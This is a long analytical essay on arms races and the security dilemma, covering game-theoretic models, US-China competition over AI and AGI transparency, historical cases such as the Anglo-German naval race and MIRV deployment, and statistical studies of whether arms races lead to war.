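Bressler and colleagues extended a later model of Fearon's and found that states become worse off as attack gets easier, but only up to a point. The usual view is that this holds throughout, because states need more weapons and fight more wars. When defence is very strong, states can keep the peace with little military spending. As attack becomes easier, they must spend more on weapons to deter a rival, until at some point they prefer to fight. If attack becomes easier still, both states can be better off on average than they were at the intermediate stage.

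States spend less on weapons when the outcome of a war depends mostly on who attacks. In Bressler and colleagues' model, an attacker's weapons count for some multiple of a defender's. If the multiple is 1 and the two forces are equal, adding 1% to one side's weapons raises its chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points. If the multiple is 4, the same addition raises it by only about 0.16 points. Wars also tend to be shorter and less costly when attackers have a large advantage. Bressler and colleagues point to ancient China, where the first emperor ended more than two centuries of war between rival states with a nine-year campaign, helped by better ways of attacking fortified cities.

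This seems to contradict Fearon because the two models define offensive advantage differently. In the simple version of Fearon's model, a stronger offence means that an attacker needs a smaller advantage in numbers, and there is no benefit from striking first. In Bressler's model, the benefit goes to whoever attacks. Fearon's version corresponds roughly to Jervis's question about money, and Bressler's to his question about timing. If only timing favours the attacker, a large buildup may do little for a state's safety, and the state would do better to protect its existing forces from a surprise attack.

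The result also depends on strong assumptions. The two states are identical, the loser disappears for good, and the winner never needs to arm again. The states must care enough about the present not to spend everything on weapons, and the gains from victory must outweigh the losses from fighting. Two nuclear powers with secure second strikes fail this last condition, so the model predicts peace between them however strong the offence is. Welfare is the sum of the two governments' expected payoffs, which count deaths only as part of the losses from fighting. Bressler and colleagues warn that a strong defence is still the best case, and that leaders have often overestimated how easy attack would be, as Germany did in 1941 and Iraq did in 1980.

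### Measuring the balance

These arguments are of little practical use if nobody can measure the offence-defence balance. Critics say that nobody can, and the record of past estimates is poor. Before 1914, most European leaders thought that attack had the advantage, but trenches and machine guns stopped their armies. Jervis believed that defence was in fact strong in the first decade of the twentieth century, and that a state could have chosen a purely defensive force if its leaders had understood the available weapons.

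Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, reply that critics exaggerate how hard the balance is to measure. They define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker has to spend $300 million to defeat forces that cost $100 million, the ratio is three. Estimating this ratio is easier than classifying every weapon as offensive or defensive, but the ratio depends on who is fighting whom. Napoleon's armies could live off the land in central Europe and moved fast enough to force decisive battles. In Russia, which was poorer, they needed long supply columns that slowed them down.

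Cogan and Panda use this approach in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*. They take four indicators from Glaser and Kaufmann, including cost and the attacker's territorial goals, to assess whether drones would help Taiwan against China. They conclude that drones can strengthen the defence only if Taiwan can buy them cheaply, keep producing them and change how its forces fight. This estimate is conditional but specific enough for a government to act on.

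A harder objection is that the balance may explain little even when historians can estimate it. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* cites a 1995 paper in which Fearon argued that the frequency of war over long historical periods does not fit the standard predictions. His argument weakens the case for using the balance to predict wars more than the case for using it to decide whether to arm, because a government needs an estimate for only one rival at one time and can also use other information about that rival.

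The missile formula shows roughly how accurate such an estimate has to be. If a government thinks *f* is between 0.4 and 0.6, it needs between 167 and 250 missiles, and it can build 250 to be safe. If *f* could be anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2, the government might need 500 missiles, or no number might be enough. In both cases its middle estimate may be wrong by 20% in either direction, but around 0.5 that only means buying some spare missiles, while around 1 the government cannot tell whether building more would help at all.

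## What a buildup tells a rival about a state's aims

A government that correctly measures the balance between attack and defence can still choose the wrong policy if it misjudges what its rival wants. The rival has the same problem, so it will treat each new ship or missile as evidence about the builder's aims.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

*Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (Jervis, 1976) describes two opposite ways a state can mishandle a rival. In the spiral model, the state threatens or punishes its rival, expecting better behaviour in return. The pressure frightens or angers the rival, which arms further or widens its aims. The state concludes that it was too mild and pushes harder, until two countries with only minor differences are close to war. In the deterrence model, the state mistakenly makes concessions, and the rival learns that threats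 work and demands more. When the state finally decides to resist, the rival does not believe it and goes too far.

The spiral model favours conciliation, while the deterrence model favours firmness. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, one policy often works where the other would make things worse. Threats are safest against a state that knows it has large ambitions, because it takes any concession as weakness. Conciliation may be safer with a state that does not see itself as an aggressor. The notes give Germany under Wilhelm II as an example of a country that forgot each aggressive act as soon as it had committed it. Concessions are also riskier when they would help the rival take more later.

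A government rarely knows enough about its rival to choose between the models with confidence. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, showed that the deterrence model assumes a highly expansionist rival that shares few interests with the defending state. The model also assumes that the rival knows the defender only wants to keep what it has, reads concessions as weakness, and judges the defender's resolve in one dispute by its conduct in others. If the rival fears the defender, firmness may backfire even when the rival is greedy.

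Glaser's main objection was that the spiral and deterrence models leave out states that are both greedy and insecure. He noted that a government facing such a state may choose the same policy as one that cannot tell which model applies. Both governments would want enough strength to deter an attack, in the least threatening form they could manage. Even historians with access to the archives find it hard to separate greed from insecurity. Glaser pointed out that evidence of German expansionism before 1914 does not refute the spiral model, because Germany may have wanted to expand out of fear.

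### Why a rival can be right to worry

Explanations of spirals often rely on psychology. In these accounts, leaders believe circumstances forced them to arm and assume the other side knows this, so they see its hostile response as malice. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, removed these biases and found that suspicion still grew.

His model has two states, each either greedy or a security seeker, and neither knows the other's type. Each has private intelligence about the other, which is right more often than not. A state becomes fearful if its intelligence suggests the other is greedy, and trusting if it suggests the other is a security seeker. If neither state attacks at the start, each decides whether to build, and then decides again whether to attack.

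Arlt's (2018) thesis on models of this kind, *Arms Races and the Onset of War*, explains how two peaceful states can end up fighting. Greedy states and fearful security seekers build, while trusting security seekers hold back. When two fearful security seekers both build, each sees the other do what a greedy state would do and becomes more afraid. If there is an advantage in striking first, both attack, although both would have been content with the status quo. Kydd stressed that without this advantage there would be no danger of war between security seekers.

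A buildup is most alarming when it comes from a state that seemed to have nothing to fear, because a state that wanted only security and trusted its rival would have held back. Glaser's example is the Obama administration's decision to move more American forces to Asia. The United States was responding to China's growing military power, but China thought the American forces already in the region were more than enough, so it saw the move as hostile.

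### A worked example

Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is greedy. It expects a greedy state to build with probability 0.9 and a security seeker to build with probability 0.6. If the rival builds, the probability that it is greedy becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%.

If the rival holds back, the same rule gives 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%. Restraint changes the estimate more than building does because it is rarer, and especially rare among greedy states. The results depend heavily on how often the government expects security seekers to build:

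| Chance that a security seeker builds | Probability that the rival is greedy, after it builds | After it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 50% |

If security-seeking states build up their arms as often as greedy states do, a rival can learn nothing about a state's aims from either a buildup or restraint. This happens when attack is easy and nearly every state is frightened enough to arm.

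The table also shows what happens when a government does not realise how threatening it looks. Suppose that security seekers in the rival's position build with probability 0.6, but the government, sure of its own good intentions, puts this at 0.2. Even if its arithmetic is correct, after seeing a buildup it will put the chance that its rival is greedy at 82%, when the evidence supports only 60%.

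These differences can change a state's policy. In the earlier example of an arms agreement, a state did better by signing only if the chance that its rival was greedy was below 25%. A state that put the chance at 50% would refuse to sign. It would have more reason to refuse if the rival built up its arms, but it would sign if it saw the rival hold back.

### How restraint can be convincing

Restraint reassures a rival only if a greedy state would be unwilling to imitate it. Suppose a state loses 1 unit of safety for each warship it leaves unbuilt, and a greedy state loses another unit in conquests it can no longer make. Gaining the rival's trust is worth 10 units to either type. A greedy state would give up four ships to be trusted, losing 8 units, but not six, which would lose it 12. A state that seeks only security would give up as many as nine. Leaving six to nine ships unbuilt would therefore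 convince the rival that the state isn't greedy, but leaving four unbuilt would not.

Kydd made the same point in general terms. A concession without military value reveals little about a state's aims, since an aggressive state would make it too, and some concessions are too dangerous for a security seeker to make. He found that weak states, and states that would lose a great deal from racing and war, are especially likely to limit their arms to signal that they are not aggressive. This is only partly encouraging for the United States and China. A war between them would do extreme damage to both, but neither is weak.

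### When a race settles who is stronger

Three years later, in *Arms Races and Arms Control*, Kydd modelled the hawkish view of arms races and got a very different result. In this model, two states openly want the same thing, such as a piece of territory, but one doesn't know how much military spending the other can bear.

The state whose finances are hidden demands a larger share. If its rival believes it is rich enough to win an arms race, the rival gives way and the two avoid the race, so a poor state can sometimes get a better deal by bluffing. If the rival is sceptical, it refuses and both arm. A rich state then spends enough to force a change, while a poor one spends only enough to protect what it has. The rival learns from this spending which kind of state it faces, and the two reach a settlement. Arlt points out that the model never ends in war, even with this uncertainty.

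Better information about strength can prevent a war. In a hypothetical example, two states are quarrelling over territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. State A has an 80% chance of winning, so it expects 70 from fighting and won't accept less. State B wrongly thinks its own chance is 50%, so it expects 40 from fighting and won't concede more than 60, and the two cannot agree. If a race shows B that its real chance is 20%, B expects only 10 from war, and any deal that gives A between 70 and 90 is better for both than fighting.

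Kydd concluded that arms races do not necessarily make war more likely and may make it less likely. He also thought arms control is hardest to achieve when states need it most, in a dispute where neither side is sure how the other would fare.

The peaceful result depends on assumptions that often fail. Arlt notes that the states in the model can divide what they are disputing and that neither gains by striking first. They also know each other's aims. She contrasts this model with a 2005 one by political scientist Branislav Slantchev, in which the states cannot divide what they are disputing and some races end in war.

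A single buildup can have the effects described in both of Kydd's models. It shows that a state can afford the weapons, but not why it wanted them. A race is more likely to calm a dispute if the rivals mainly disagree about who is stronger, and is likely to worsen it if each mainly wonders whether the other would attack.

### What the United States and China know about each other

In his 2024 article, Glaser applies this reasoning to current rivalries and advises governments not to assume that a rival is only greedy or only insecure, because many states are both. He suspects that America's main rivals are. When a state is in a security dilemma, he recommends defensive forces, restraint and negotiated limits. His model for such limits is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up most missile defences, so that neither had to fear losing its ability to retaliate.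 He thinks the superpowers should also have agreed to ban missiles with several warheads, because deploying them left both less secure.

Glaser judges whether two states face a security dilemma by their geography and weapons as well as their motives. The Pacific makes it virtually impossible for the United States and China to invade each other, and both can have nuclear forces that would survive an attack. If they had only their homelands to worry about, they should have little trouble avoiding a military competition.

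China regards Taiwan as part of its territory, and the United States rejects the use of force to settle the matter. Glaser does not consider this strictly a security dilemma, because the two countries disagree about what the status quo should be. Even weapons that could only defend Taiwan would alarm Beijing, since they might encourage the island to declare independence. Buying purely defensive weapons, which Jervis saw as a way out of the dilemma, would therefore not help much. Sovereignty over the island would also be hard to divide, so Kydd's hawkish model is not very reassuring here.

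Other specialists reject the idea of a security dilemma over Taiwan. *Scared Strait* (Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher, 2024) is a reply to three scholars who wanted Washington and Taipei to do more to reassure Beijing. It agrees that deterrence needs assurances as well as threats, but calls it an error to say that the three governments are caught in a security dilemma. If experts who have studied the same dispute for years disagree about whether it is a security dilemma, officials are unlikely to be much surer about China's aims in AI.

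Each government's stated aims in AI fit more than one type of state. The Trump administration called its July 2025 policy *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, and the president has since boasted of the American lead. China's State Council set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). But in a December 2021 position paper to the United Nations, China urged major countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and its top diplomat has more recently called for joint development.

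A state could easily make any of these statements whatever its aims. A greedy China would also ask others to forgo military advantage, especially if it was behind, and a frightened United States would also say that it intended to win. The 2017 plan is somewhat better evidence, since it guided spending, but a country may want to lead in AI either to dominate others or because it fears that they will dominate it. In the terms of the worked example, both types of state would announce such a goal with nearly the same probability, so the announcement should hardly change anyone's estimate of which type a state is.

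### The case for getting through the uncertainty quickly

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that the most dangerous time is the long period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do, what they intend and what would provoke them. She defines AGI as a system able to reason, learn and plan on its own across many fields. She concludes that a fast approach to AGI that rivals can observe would be safer than a slow one that they cannot see clearly. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, regards speed itself as a danger.

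Kreps compares the present with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects AGI to reduce such ignorance. It could estimate how sanctions would affect both economies, what a blockade would do to a country's domestic politics, or how likely a proxy conflict is to spread. Governments and companies would run separate systems but agree on how to test them and present the results. Rivals could then share a view of where a particular move would lead, even if they still disagreed about their goals.

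Her argument depends on moderate transparency, meaning that the main governments and companies can follow each other's progress through published test results, model disclosures and the amount of computing power in use. It also depends on AGI making useful forecasts that both sides would trust.

Kreps's argument depends more on transparency than on speed. She compares a fast, visible approach with a slow, hidden one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of speed from that of visibility. A slow, visible approach would also let rivals follow each other's progress, and it would leave more time to correct mistakes. A fast, hidden approach would produce a very capable system sooner without removing the uncertainty she considers dangerous. To justify acceleration, she would have to show that moving faster makes progress easier to see.

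Racing may instead make states more secretive, since a state that races because it fears falling behind has a reason to hide its progress. Kreps concedes that AI has no equivalent of a missile count, because much of the important progress is in data, private code and computing clusters. She also accepts that transparency is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that discloses its progress may be at a disadvantage if its rival does not, and that China might see secrecy as a way to gain a first-mover advantage. The collection's editors ask whether competitive pressure would make transparency and shared understanding less likely, even after AGI arrives.

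The forecasting premise has a timing problem. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so most of the help would come only after the dangerous period, and even a much faster programme might leave many years of uncertainty. She expects simulation systems with some of AGI's abilities sooner, but warns that unregulated systems just short of AGI, built in secret, could make the ambiguity worse. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to being right, acceleration can shorten the period of uncertainty only slightly.

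Better forecasting would solve only part of the problem. If a government had underestimated how often frightened states build, a good system might correct the error and lower its estimate of the chance that the rival is greedy from 82% to 60%. But if greedy and frightened states behave alike, even a perfect forecaster would stay at its starting estimate of 50%, because the rival's conduct would contain no information about its aims.

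In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, a theoretical paper on conflict, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) distinguish three problems a state may face. It may be unsure of its rival's preferences or capabilities, observe its rival's actions imperfectly, or be wrong about what its rival believes. The disclosures Kreps hopes for would help with imperfect observation. A shared simulation might help governments understand what others believe, if they trusted it. Neither would reveal what a government would do with a decisive lead, which is probably what its rival most wants to know.

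### Whether a buildup or pause in AI would be a signal

An AI buildup is partly visible. Kreps suggests that governments could track computing power and use a site's electricity consumption to verify development. These measures can show that a country is building on a large scale, but not why. Companies would build data centres for profit even in a country with no military ambitions. If a greedy state would allow such a boom with probability 0.95 and a security seeker with probability 0.9, seeing a boom raises the estimate that a rival is greedy from 50% to only 51%. A programme that clearly served only military purposes would be much more informative, but it is also the kind that rivals are least likely to be able to see.

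Companies also make it harder for a rival to infer a government's intentions from what it sees. Kreps notes that commercial developers lead much of the most advanced work, and that their timelines and incentives may differ from their governments'. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, gives a rival something of value, so it might count as a costly signal of good intentions. The American plan of 2025 endorses such releases, and Kreps argues that they make development easier to check. But the plan is titled "Winning the Race", and a company may publish weights just to attract users, so a Chinese official would have little reason to take a release as a sign of restraint by Washington.

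A pause could be a stronger signal, since a racing state would give up a good deal by pausing and a greedy state probably more. But the rival has to know the pause is real. In the worked example, greedy states hold back with probability 0.1 and security seekers with probability 0.4. Suppose half of the states of each type that keep working can appear to have stopped. A rival would then see an apparent pause from 55% of greedy states and 70% of security seekers. On seeing one, it would lower its estimate that the state is greedy from 50% to 44%, compared with 20% if it could detect all hidden work. If nine in ten could hide their work, the estimate would fall only to 49%.

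The state that paused would give up just as much in either case. A security seeker that expected its rival to learn so little from a pause would have less reason to try one, even if it would gladly stop once the rival could be sure that it had. Better verification would therefore make restraint more attractive as well as easier to believe. Kreps thinks that countries could start with a series of small verifiable steps, and her proposals for tracking computing power and auditing hardware would be at least as useful for a pause as for a race.

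## Past arms races judged by the test

### Germany's challenge at sea

In 1898 Germany had the strongest army in Europe and a small navy. It did not need a large battle fleet to fight either of its likely enemies, France and Russia, which had been allies since 1894. Alfred Tirpitz, the admiral who took over the Imperial Navy Office in 1897, wanted one because he considered Britain Germany's most dangerous enemy at sea. He did not expect to match the Royal Navy, but he wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain would make concessions rather than risk the losses of a battle.

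In *Arms Races in International Politics* (2016), edited by Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson, the historian Matthew Seligmann explains why Tirpitz thought he could afford this. Britain had an empire to guard, so many of its battleships would be far away. German ships only had to fight in the North Sea, so they didn't need the range or comfortable living quarters of British ships. Conscript crews were cheap. Battleship design had changed little since 1894, so Tirpitz assumed prices would stay fairly steady.

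These assumptions failed one after another. Britain made an alliance with Japan in 1902, settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and brought battleships home. German conscripts left after three years, just as they were becoming useful. A British attaché reported that some German officers did not count their ships as fighting assets between October, when the new recruits arrived, and February. The new British battleship *Dreadnought* then made the price estimates too low. German battleships launched in 1902 and 1903 had cost 24 million marks each, and the last ones ready for the war cost 45 million.

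Tirpitz could not have foreseen the *Dreadnought* in 1898, but he had recent evidence about how Britain would respond to a fleet built against it. For two decades Britain had spent heavily to outbuild France and Russia together, so it was unlikely to let a third navy threaten its home waters.

Germany also had better options. It could have spent the money on its army, which it would need in any war with France and Russia, or tried to stay on good terms with Britain. If it wanted a weapon against Britain, it could have prepared to attack merchant ships. Sir Edmond Slade, a former head of British naval intelligence, feared this far more than German battleships, because Britain imported much of its food and Germany had the world's second largest merchant fleet, whose ships it could arm. Tirpitz spent as little on such preparations as he could. Raiders would probably have alarmed Britain too,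 but they would have cost much less.

By 1912 the German government was putting the army first. In May 1914 Tirpitz's deputy, Eduard Capelle, wrote that British growth had endangered the whole foundation of German fleet policy. Britain had moved closer to France and Russia, partly because of the fleet. During the war, Germany kept its battleships in harbour most of the time for fear of losing them.

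Losing the race also changed what the German navy wanted. Tirpitz had argued for years against provoking anyone, because he needed at least two decades of peace to finish his programme. By October 1913 he was saying that a great nation would do better to fight for the highest goal, and perhaps go down, than to give it up. The widening of the Kiel Canal, which would let the largest German ships move safely between the Baltic and the North Sea, was due to be finished in the summer of 1914, and after that year British building would leave Germany further behind. This doesn't make the naval race the main cause of the war, because Berlin's decisive fears in July 1914 were about the Russian army. By then London and Berlin were also tacitly settling into a ratio of three British capital ships (the largest warships) to two German ones.

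Glaser counts the German fleet among the suboptimal buildups, and few historians defend it. Seligmann calls the contest unnecessary and unwinnable, and points out that it contradicts Mearsheimer's 2001 claim that states do not start arms races that are unlikely to improve their position. Historians disagree much more about why Germany built the fleet. The German historian Eckart Kehr and his followers thought conservative elites built it to win over the middle class and patriotic workers. Tirpitz's biographer Patrick Kelly stresses Tirpitz's ambition for his own department. Seligmann thinks the main motive was influence in world affairs. Kehr's and Kelly's explanations imply that domestic interests distorted German policy, while Seligmann's implies that the government pursued a reasonable aim with a plan that could not achieve it.

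### Britain's reply

As an island with a small army, Britain had to respond to the German programme in some way. Besides building extra ships, John Fisher, who became the navy's professional head in 1904, wanted the fleet ready to fight at any moment. He also wanted each class of ship to be superior to the one before, a practice he called "plunging".

An earlier director of naval construction, Nathaniel Barnaby, had doubted that this was wise, because Britain had the largest fleet and so the most to lose when a new design made old ships obsolete. Fisher replied that Britain could build faster and in greater numbers than anyone else, so it could replace its ships sooner. It would also know about each change before its rivals, who might be left with half-built ships of the old type.

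The *Dreadnought*, which carried a single calibre of heavy gun and used turbine engines, was the first result. Whether building it threw away Britain's lead depends on how soon others would have built such a ship. The Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti had proposed one in print in 1903. By 1905 the United States was designing one and Japan had started building a battleship planned along similar lines, so waiting would probably have gained Britain very little.

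After that, battleships grew quickly. The *Queen Elizabeth*, which came eight years after the *Dreadnought*, was almost 80% heavier and cost about £3.0 million, against £1.8 million. British naval spending rose 32%, from £36.8 million in 1904–05 to £48.7 million in 1913–14. German naval spending rose 105%, from 233 million marks in 1905 to 479 million in 1914. Seligmann uses these percentages to show how much harder the race was on Germany, but they exaggerate the difference, because at about 20 marks to the pound each country had added roughly £12 million a year. Britain bore the increase more easily because its spending started from a higher level and the 1909 budget had widened its tax base. The German central government had no comparable source of revenue and had a huge army to pay for.

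Britain had cheaper options. Germany wanted to cap the size of ships, and Tirpitz sounded out the British about it in 1908. Fisher replied, "Tell him I'll see him d—d first". Seligmann thinks Britain would probably have won a race in numbers alone, as it had against France and Russia, and that plunging was a tactical choice. If so, Britain was right to race but may have paid more than necessary. A cap would also have been risky, because the Germans would have competed on terms Tirpitz had chosen, and either side could have broken it once a better design appeared.

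Some historians deny that the *Dreadnought* was mainly an answer to Germany. Nicholas Lambert, in *Sir John Fisher's Naval Revolution* (1999), argues that Fisher was worried about money and about French and Russian threats to trade, and that he preferred fast battle cruisers and submarines to battleships. Fisher had sketched the ship before he took office. If Lambert is right, Britain's early steps were modernisation rather than racing. They could still pass Glaser's test, since new technology can also justify a buildup. By 1912 the German threat was beyond dispute. Germany planned to add 15,000 men to its navy and keep about four-fifths of it on a war footing. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, dropped his planned savings.

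### Rearming against Hitler

The popular view is that Britain and France made the opposite mistake in the 1930s, arming too little and too late. Hitler took power in January 1933, left the disarmament conference that October, and announced an air force and conscription in 1935. A British official committee had already named Germany as the "ultimate potential enemy" early in 1934. But Hitler's intentions were less clear, and many people in Britain thought Germany had real grievances about the 1919 peace treaty and might settle down once these were addressed.

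Japan and Italy were also dangers. Japan had seized Manchuria, Italy had attacked Ethiopia, and British planners doubted that they could fight both countries and Germany at once. The Depression had cut tax revenue. France had fewer young men to conscript in the late 1930s because few children had been born during the First World War.

Britain and France could have armed harder from 1934, used force when German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, or looked for a firm alliance with the Soviet Union. They chose to build up gradually. British defence spending rose from about £108 million in 1933 to £186 million in 1936 and almost £400 million in 1938. France began a large programme in September 1936. In a History News Network article on whether arms races cause wars, Joseph Maiolo says British and French leaders hoped to arm just enough to deter Hitler and bring him to negotiate.

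Churchill thought Britain had started rearming too late. In *The Gathering Storm* (1948) he argued that the year gained by the Munich agreement of 1938, which gave Hitler the German-speaking parts of Czechoslovakia, had left Britain and France worse off relative to Germany. The economic historian George Peden, in *British Rearmament and the Treasury* (1979), judged the officials who held spending down more favourably. He argued that a limited budget made the services set priorities and helped put air defence first, and that Britain also had to protect its finances for a long war.

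There is something in both views. Weapons bought early in a period of rapid change may be useless later, and some of the aircraft that France ordered in 1934 were outclassed by 1939. Britain's Hurricane and Spitfire fighters reached their squadrons only in late 1937 and 1938, so a larger order in 1934 would have produced more biplanes. Factories, machine tools and trained workers would not have gone out of date in the same way, and Britain could have invested in these sooner. Richard Overy's figures in *The Air War* (1980) show how much that capacity mattered:

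| Aircraft built | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 7,940 | 8,295 |
| 1940 | 15,049 | 10,247 |

The case for having armed at all is strong. After France surrendered in the summer of 1940, Britain relied on fighters and radar it had bought in the previous few years. France had also rearmed and still lost in six weeks, but this is weak evidence against its arms policy. The Allied armies were not badly outnumbered in May 1940, and most historians attribute the defeat to where the French placed their best troops and how slowly their commanders reacted.

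British and French rearmament seems to have pushed Hitler towards an earlier war. On Maiolo's account, by 1937 the rivals were in an armaments spiral, and Hitler slowly realised that his advisers were right and he could not win it. When he threatened Czechoslovakia in 1938, his generals told him that an invasion would start a war Germany would lose. Chamberlain hoped the Munich settlement would slow the race by removing the grievances behind it, but every major power sped up its arms programme, which left Hitler with less time. Overy argues instead that in 1939 Hitler expected Britain and France to back down over Poland and was planning for a major war only in the early 1940s. On this view, the pressure of the race mattered less than Hitler's misjudgement of British and French resolve.

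Even if Maiolo is right, rearmament was not necessarily a mistake. Hitler wanted to conquer eastern Europe, so if Britain and France had not armed, he would probably have fought later with a much greater advantage. In Glaser's terms, they may have had to accept a higher chance of war in 1939 to get a better chance of surviving it. A stronger criticism is that they made the mistake Huntington warned about and responded late, so their rearmament gave Hitler a reason to strike early before it could make an attack look hopeless.

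Glaser's 2004 study does not assess British and French rearmament. On this evidence the two governments were right to arm, and their worst error was expanding industrial capacity too slowly. That judgement depends on knowing what Hitler wanted. If he had wanted only to settle limited grievances, as many hoped, a rapid British buildup in 1934 might have looked as foolish as the German fleet.

### Several warheads on one missile

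In 1968 the United States first flight-tested MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which allowed one missile to carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. It deployed them on land-based Minuteman III missiles in 1970 and on submarines in 1971. The Soviet Union was catching up in numbers of missiles and had begun building a missile defence around Moscow, which more warheads could overwhelm. MIRVs were also a cheap way to cover more targets, since the United States could add warheads without building more missiles.

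Critics said at the time that the lead would not last. Soviet missiles were bigger than American ones and could eventually carry more warheads. The Soviet Union tested its first MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them about two years later. The 1972 treaty on missile defence removed one of the main reasons for MIRVs, but the United States kept deploying them.

The results were roughly what the missile arithmetic predicts when one missile can destroy more than one enemy missile. The Soviet Union eventually had 308 SS-18s, its largest missiles, with up to ten warheads each, or up to 3,080 in total. Attacking all 1,054 American land-based missiles with two warheads per silo would have taken about 2,100, so the SS-18s alone could have done it with nearly a thousand warheads left over. In the late 1970s, many Americans became alarmed that their land-based missiles were vulnerable. Henry Kissinger,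 the national security adviser when deployment began, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

Glaser considers the deployment a mistake, but it is unclear whether the ban he would have preferred was achievable. In April 1970 the United States proposed one that required inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow would not accept. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production and deployment that still allowed testing, which would have let it catch up with American technology and then deploy quickly if the agreement collapsed. Neither side found the other's offer attractive, and it is hard to know whether a more serious negotiation would have worked. The best time to negotiate a ban was before the American tests had gone far, because other countries can watch a missile test from a distance but cannot see inside a missile in its silo.

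The harm was also smaller than feared. The United States kept about half of its strategic warheads on submarines, which the SS-18s could not target. The Soviet Union kept most of its warheads on land, where accurate American missiles could threaten them. MIRVs made a crisis more dangerous for both countries, but they left the Soviet force more exposed than the American one. Critics and defenders of the decision disagree about how much this asymmetry mattered.

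### Green's case for competing

The political scientist Brendan Green argues in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) that the United States did well to keep competing. In his view, Jervis's case for stopping once both sides could retaliate assumes that a secure second strike is easy to achieve and recognise. Green argues that American leaders in the 1970s did not think the balance was settled and had some reason for their doubt.

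Green says states keep competing when the balance might still change, when they are unsure how other governments will interpret it, and when they doubt their own political system can keep up with the rival's. The Nixon administration had this last doubt because Congress was reluctant to pay for more missiles during the Vietnam War, while Soviet leaders had no such problem. Green sees arms control and competition as parts of the same policy. In his reading, the 1972 limits on missile numbers were a way to restrain the Soviet Union where it was strong and move the competition to accuracy, warheads and tracking submarines, where the United States was strong. MIRVs, which put several warheads on one missile, fitted this approach.

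Green thinks the policy worked. In a 2017 article, he and Austin Long drew on Soviet evidence to argue that in the last years of the Cold War, Moscow doubted its ability to retaliate. American submarines were trailing Soviet ones, and newer American missiles were accurate enough to threaten silos and command posts. The Soviet Union spent heavily on mobile missiles and protected headquarters, and it built a system that could order retaliation even if an attack had killed its leaders. CIA estimates put Soviet military spending at around 15% of national output in the 1980s, compared with about 6% in the United States, which had the larger economy.

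The same evidence also supports Green's critics. A government that fears it cannot retaliate has more reason to launch at the first sign of an attack. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty judged it a false alarm. If the competition raised the chance of an accidental nuclear war even slightly, that added risk may outweigh any bargaining advantage. Green judges the competition by how it turned out, but one decade without a disaster is weak evidence about how large the risk was.

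It is also hard to show that the pressure ended the Cold War. History News Network notes that Cold War hawks took the Soviet collapse as proof that racing had worked. Others credit Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to stop racing and loosen his hold on Eastern Europe. Maiolo says recent research emphasises that both the dangers and the expense of the race convinced Gorbachev and Reagan to end it. Racing may have helped persuade Gorbachev to settle, but a less worried Soviet leadership might also have settled, and a more frightened one might have refused.

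Green's strongest point concerns the alternative to deploying MIRVs. Glaser compares deployment with a world in which both sides agreed to a ban, while Green compares competing with a world in which the United States held back and the Soviet Union kept building. The deployment fails Glaser's test if a ban that both sides could trust was available in 1969 or 1970. Otherwise, the decision is much easier to defend, though it still had to be worth the risk.

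### Counting wars that follow races

Historians can keep disagreeing about three cases, so political scientists have also looked for patterns in large collections of disputes. Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. An arms race preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those (82%) led to war. Of the 71 disputes without an arms race, only three (4%) led to war.

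Critics attacked his method. He had divided the world wars into separate disputes between pairs of countries, so one war appeared many times. He also measured a race by multiplying the two countries' rates of growth in military spending, so a very large increase by one could produce a high score even if the other had hardly changed its spending.

Paul Diehl (1983) merged the linked disputes, which left 86. He called a buildup mutual only if both countries' military spending had grown by an average of at least 8% a year over the previous three years. Three of the 12 disputes that followed a mutual buildup ended in war (25%), compared with 10 of the other 74 (14%). Ten of the 13 wars did not follow a mutual buildup. With so few cases, one fewer war among the 12 would have lowered the 25% to 17%. Diehl's results are as fragile as Wallace's, but they show that much of the relationship Wallace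 found came from how the data were coded.

Wallace defended his results, and the debate went on for years. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample tried to settle it by comparing the rival measures and sets of great-power disputes. She concluded that disputes were more likely to escalate when both sides had been building up their arms, and that some disputes that ended peacefully were followed by war between the same countries within five years. The pattern was weaker after 1945, when the great powers had nuclear weapons.

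All of these studies begin with countries already in a dispute, so if arming prevents disputes from starting, they miss its main benefit. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, therefore looked at pairs of strategic rivals between 1816 and 1993, whether or not they were in a dispute. They found that arms races made disputes and wars more likely, with little sign of a deterrent effect. This is the best statistical evidence for the view that races are dangerous, though it compares rivals that raced with rivals that did not, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

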